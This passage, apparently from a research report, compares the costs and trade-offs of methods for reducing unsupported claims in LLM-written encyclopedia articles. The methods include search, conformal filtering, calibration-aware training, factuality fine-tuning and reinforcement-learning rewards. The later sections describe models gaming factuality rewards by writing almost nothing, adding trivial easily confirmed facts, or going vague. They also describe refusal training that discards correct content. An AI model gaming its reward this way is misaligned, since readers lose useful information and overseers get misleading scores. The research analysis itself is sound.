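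The later version of LLMpedia puts the share of unverifiable claims at 30.5%. If one OpenAI search per article removed all of them, each removal would cost about 0.4 cents, slightly more than with self-grounding. No search would remove them all, so the actual cost per removal would be higher. But this comparison leaves out the new facts and citations that a search can add.

Searching also takes time. A system such as STORM generates questions based on earlier answers, so it can't send them all in one batch. Five rounds could take five days at the batch price, and immediate answers cost full price. Self-grounding adds only one round. Researchers also lose information when a system searches, because an article written from retrieved pages no longer shows what the model learned in training.

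Writing several drafts keeps that information and can expose guesses, but Saeed and Razniewski ruled it out as too expensive. Generating five fact sheets and keeping only the facts that recur would cost less than half as much as writing four more drafts. Nobody appears to have tested this on encyclopedia articles.

OpenAI now marks GPT-5-mini as deprecated and recommends GPT-6.1 Terra for most new work of this kind. Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, so if the token counts stayed the same, self-grounding would cost $2,100 to $3,400 per million articles. With GPT-6 Luna, which costs $0.10 and $0.50, it would cost $210 to $340. The search fee is the same for both, so as models get cheaper, searching makes up a larger share of each article's cost.

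### Lost content as a cost

These drawbacks don't include the information readers lose when an article leaves claims out. Suppose an article on the Ostrey Valley School makes 20 claims, and an editor checks them against a county history. The history doesn't settle seven of the claims, but four of those seven are true. A cautious model then writes a shorter article that keeps nine of the supported claims and one of the four true but unverifiable ones.

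| | Full article | Cautious article |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 10 |
| Supported | 12 (60%) | 9 (90%) |
| Refuted | 1 (5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Unverifiable | 7 (35%) | 1 (10%) |
| Precision | 92% | 100% |
| True claims | 16 | 10 |

Every percentage has improved, but the reader has lost six true facts along with four false ones.

VeriScore's $F_1@K$, which combines the supported share with recall, can detect this loss, though the result depends on $K$, the number of claims it expects. For an article with $S$ supported claims out of $A$, and as long as $S$ is no greater than $K$, the formula simplifies to

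$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{A + K}.$$

If $K$ is 12, the cautious article scores 82% and the full article 75%. If $K$ is 20, both score 60%. If $K$ is 30, the full article scores higher, at 48% to 45%. Choosing $K$ therefore means deciding how much an article should contain.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false statement does. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, derive a simple rule for this. Let $u$ be the value of including a true statement and $h$ the harm of including a false one. A statement with probability $p$ of being true is worth including if $pu \ge (1-p)h$, which means

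$$p \ge \frac{h}{u + h}.$$

LLMpedia's threshold of 0.75 is right if a false statement does three times as much harm as a true one does good. At that ratio, the cautious article is better, because removing four false claims prevents 12 units of harm, while removing six true ones loses six units of good. If true and false statements counted equally, the full article would be better. For claims about a living person's crimes, an editor might decide that a false statement does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good, which would raise the threshold to 0.95.

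The rule requires accurate probability estimates, but small errors do limited damage. Luo and colleagues show that if every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, a wrong decision about a statement loses at most $(u + h)\epsilon$ in expected value. With $h = 3u$ and estimates within 0.1, the loss is at most 40% of the value of one true statement.

### Methods that leave claims out

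Conformal factuality, a 2024 method by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, chooses the threshold from labelled examples. Suppose people have checked every claim in 99 answers, and a model has scored each claim for confidence. For each answer, a program finds the lowest threshold that removes all the wrong claims. It then uses the 90th lowest of these 99 thresholds to filter new answers. If a new answer is of the same kind, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim left after filtering is correct.

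That guarantee would be hard to use for encyclopedia articles. One wrong claim is enough to make an article fail, so an article with 160 facts would need a very strict threshold, and an empty article would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also fails if people set the threshold using labeled answers about famous subjects and the program then applies it to obscure ones, such as village schools.

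Luo and colleagues instead train a model to choose what to leave out as it writes. Their method, calibration-aware generation, is for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It starts with 5,000 questions from a forum for simple explanations:

1. The model reasons about each question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning against search results.
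3. A program labels a step "reliable" if at least a set share of its claims has support, and "unreliable" otherwise. Steps without factual claims get a third label.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps. It may soften or remove the rest but may not add anything.
5. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers, so that it learns to produce both by itself.

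Smaller models then get a second round of training, in which a larger model that has already learned the method corrects their attempts.

The result resembles self-grounding, in which the model simply gives a number when prompted, except that these ratings come from training on thousands of outside checks.

The table shows averages over five sets of questions, before and after the first round of training.

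| Model | Supported share | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% → 70.8% | 79.4% → 73.1% | 65.6% → 69.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% | 67.5% → 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% | 61.5% → 71.8% |

A larger share of each of the three models' claims was supported, and only Qwen3-8B lost much recall. By contrast, training Qwen3-8B to refuse questions it would probably get wrong cut its $F_1$ to 30.2%, because a refusal also leaves out all the correct claims the model could have made.

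However, the recall figures probably understate how much content was lost. With this method, the Qwen models' final answers were 56% to 63% shorter. Luo and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of supported claims across the models' answers, and an answer gets no credit for supported claims beyond $K$. If $K$ is 15, an answer that drops from 30 supported claims to 15 keeps a recall of 100%. Some of the missing text was surely padding, but recall doesn't measure how much.

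The best threshold for a reliable step was between 0.4 and 0.5, so a step could pass even if more than half of its claims had no support. A threshold that low suits a score that rewards quantity as well as accuracy. An encyclopedia that followed the harm rule with LLMpedia's values would need a stricter threshold.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its labels. When they changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers grew longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. A similar test would be useful for self-grounding. If raising the score of the 1931 fire on the fact sheet didn't make the fire more likely to appear in the article, the scores would have little effect on what the model writes.

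Their experiments also compared calibration-aware generation with retrieval from outside sources. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's $F_1$ rose from 39.9% to 49.7% with calibration-aware generation, to 84.4% with retrieved documents and to 86.5% with both. On a more varied set of questions, the two remedies helped about equally, raising $F_1$ from 71.2% to 73.4% and 73.2%. The biography result may somewhat overstate the benefit of retrieval if the model and the checker read the same pages. Even so, a gap this large suggests that when a model lacks the facts about a person, looking them up works much better than choosing carefully among its beliefs.

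Readers lose less when a model softens a claim than when it deletes it. "A fire may have destroyed the school in 1931" gives a local historian something to investigate. But hedges are useful only if they separate doubtful claims from firm ones, which they can't do if the model puts "reportedly" in every sentence.

### Moving the cost into training

Training takes a lot of computation up front, but it adds no extra step each time the model writes an article. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) trained models on the models' own statements after filtering out the doubtful ones. For the biography test, each model wrote ten biographies of each of about 7,200 people, and a program split them into claims. A small classifier called a probe then used the model's internal activations to predict whether each claim was true. The researchers discarded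 the claims that failed this check, used another model to combine the rest into a text, and trained the original model on the results. If no claims remained, they used a refusal as the training text.

Mistral 7B, an open model, changed as follows when it wrote about people outside the training set:

| Training data | Supported share | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
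| Own claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own claims that pass the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The model's own judgment was a better filter than Wikipedia, even though it let more false claims into the training data. Newman and colleagues found that the advantage was generally greatest for rarely mentioned subjects, which is encouraging for an encyclopedia that covers many of them. They also found that the claims only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than those only the Wikipedia filter accepted, so part of the advantage may come from vagueness.

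Random selection produced about half of the improvement, which suggests that much of the improvement came from writing less and refusing more. Biographies had about 19 supported claims each before training and about 8 afterward, calculated by multiplying the number of claims by the supported share. Some of this loss was deliberate, because the researchers shortened the training texts to make the filters comparable. A publisher could use longer training texts, but the supported share would probably be lower.

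Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The choice of score matters in much the same way as the judge's rule on missing evidence. A score based on the share of claims that are supported penalizes an unverifiable claim as heavily as a refuted one, while a score based only on contradictions does not directly penalize unverifiable claims.

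Rewarding the supported share encourages a model to write less, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out. A version of its reward that Luo and colleagues used for comparison adds two terms to counter this:

$$r = \text{supported share} + \lambda \log(1 + S) + \mu \times \text{relevance}.$$

Here $S$ is again the number of supported claims, another model judges relevance, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weight of each term. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that a model can also inflate a reward for detail. It can add facts that are easy to confirm but of little use, such as that the Ostrey Valley School had pupils.

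*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward based only on contradictions. An answer scores 0 if a checking model finds any contradiction between it and the retrieved pages, and 1 otherwise. After this training, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were ones the evidence didn't support.

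The reward had no direct penalty for unverifiable claims, but it still removed many unsupported ones. This is probably because a single contradiction forfeits the whole reward, so every doubtful claim is a risk. If each doubtful claim has a 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with 20 of them passes 36% of the time and an answer with ten passes 60% of the time. Claims that no page could contradict, such as those about an invented former pupil, would still not put the reward at risk.

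A model could exploit this reward by writing almost nothing. Chen and colleagues prevent that with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior. When the penalty was too weak, the model produced short, uninformative answers. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that weren't contradicted, and the model added correct but less relevant statements. When rewarded for the share of claims that were supported, the model shifted toward general statements, and its score on a test of overall answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward.

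Luo and colleagues could not reproduce the gain on biographies. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the same all-or-nothing reward, the share of its claims in biographies that were supported fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. They used different training questions and a different checker, and researchers often tune a rival method less carefully than their own. Until someone else repeats the experiment, it is unclear how reliably this reward works.

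Checking answers during training is a large part of the expense. Chen and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each training question in advance and had the checking model read each answer once, without splitting it into claims. This made checking two to four times faster than with VeriScore, but it still occupied eight high-end graphics processors.

These methods also require access to the model's weights or to a service that will train it. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5-mini, LLMpedia's main model, and has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so nobody could have used these methods on that model. Researchers could use them on Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, but both are far larger than the models in these experiments, which had at most 14 billion parameters.
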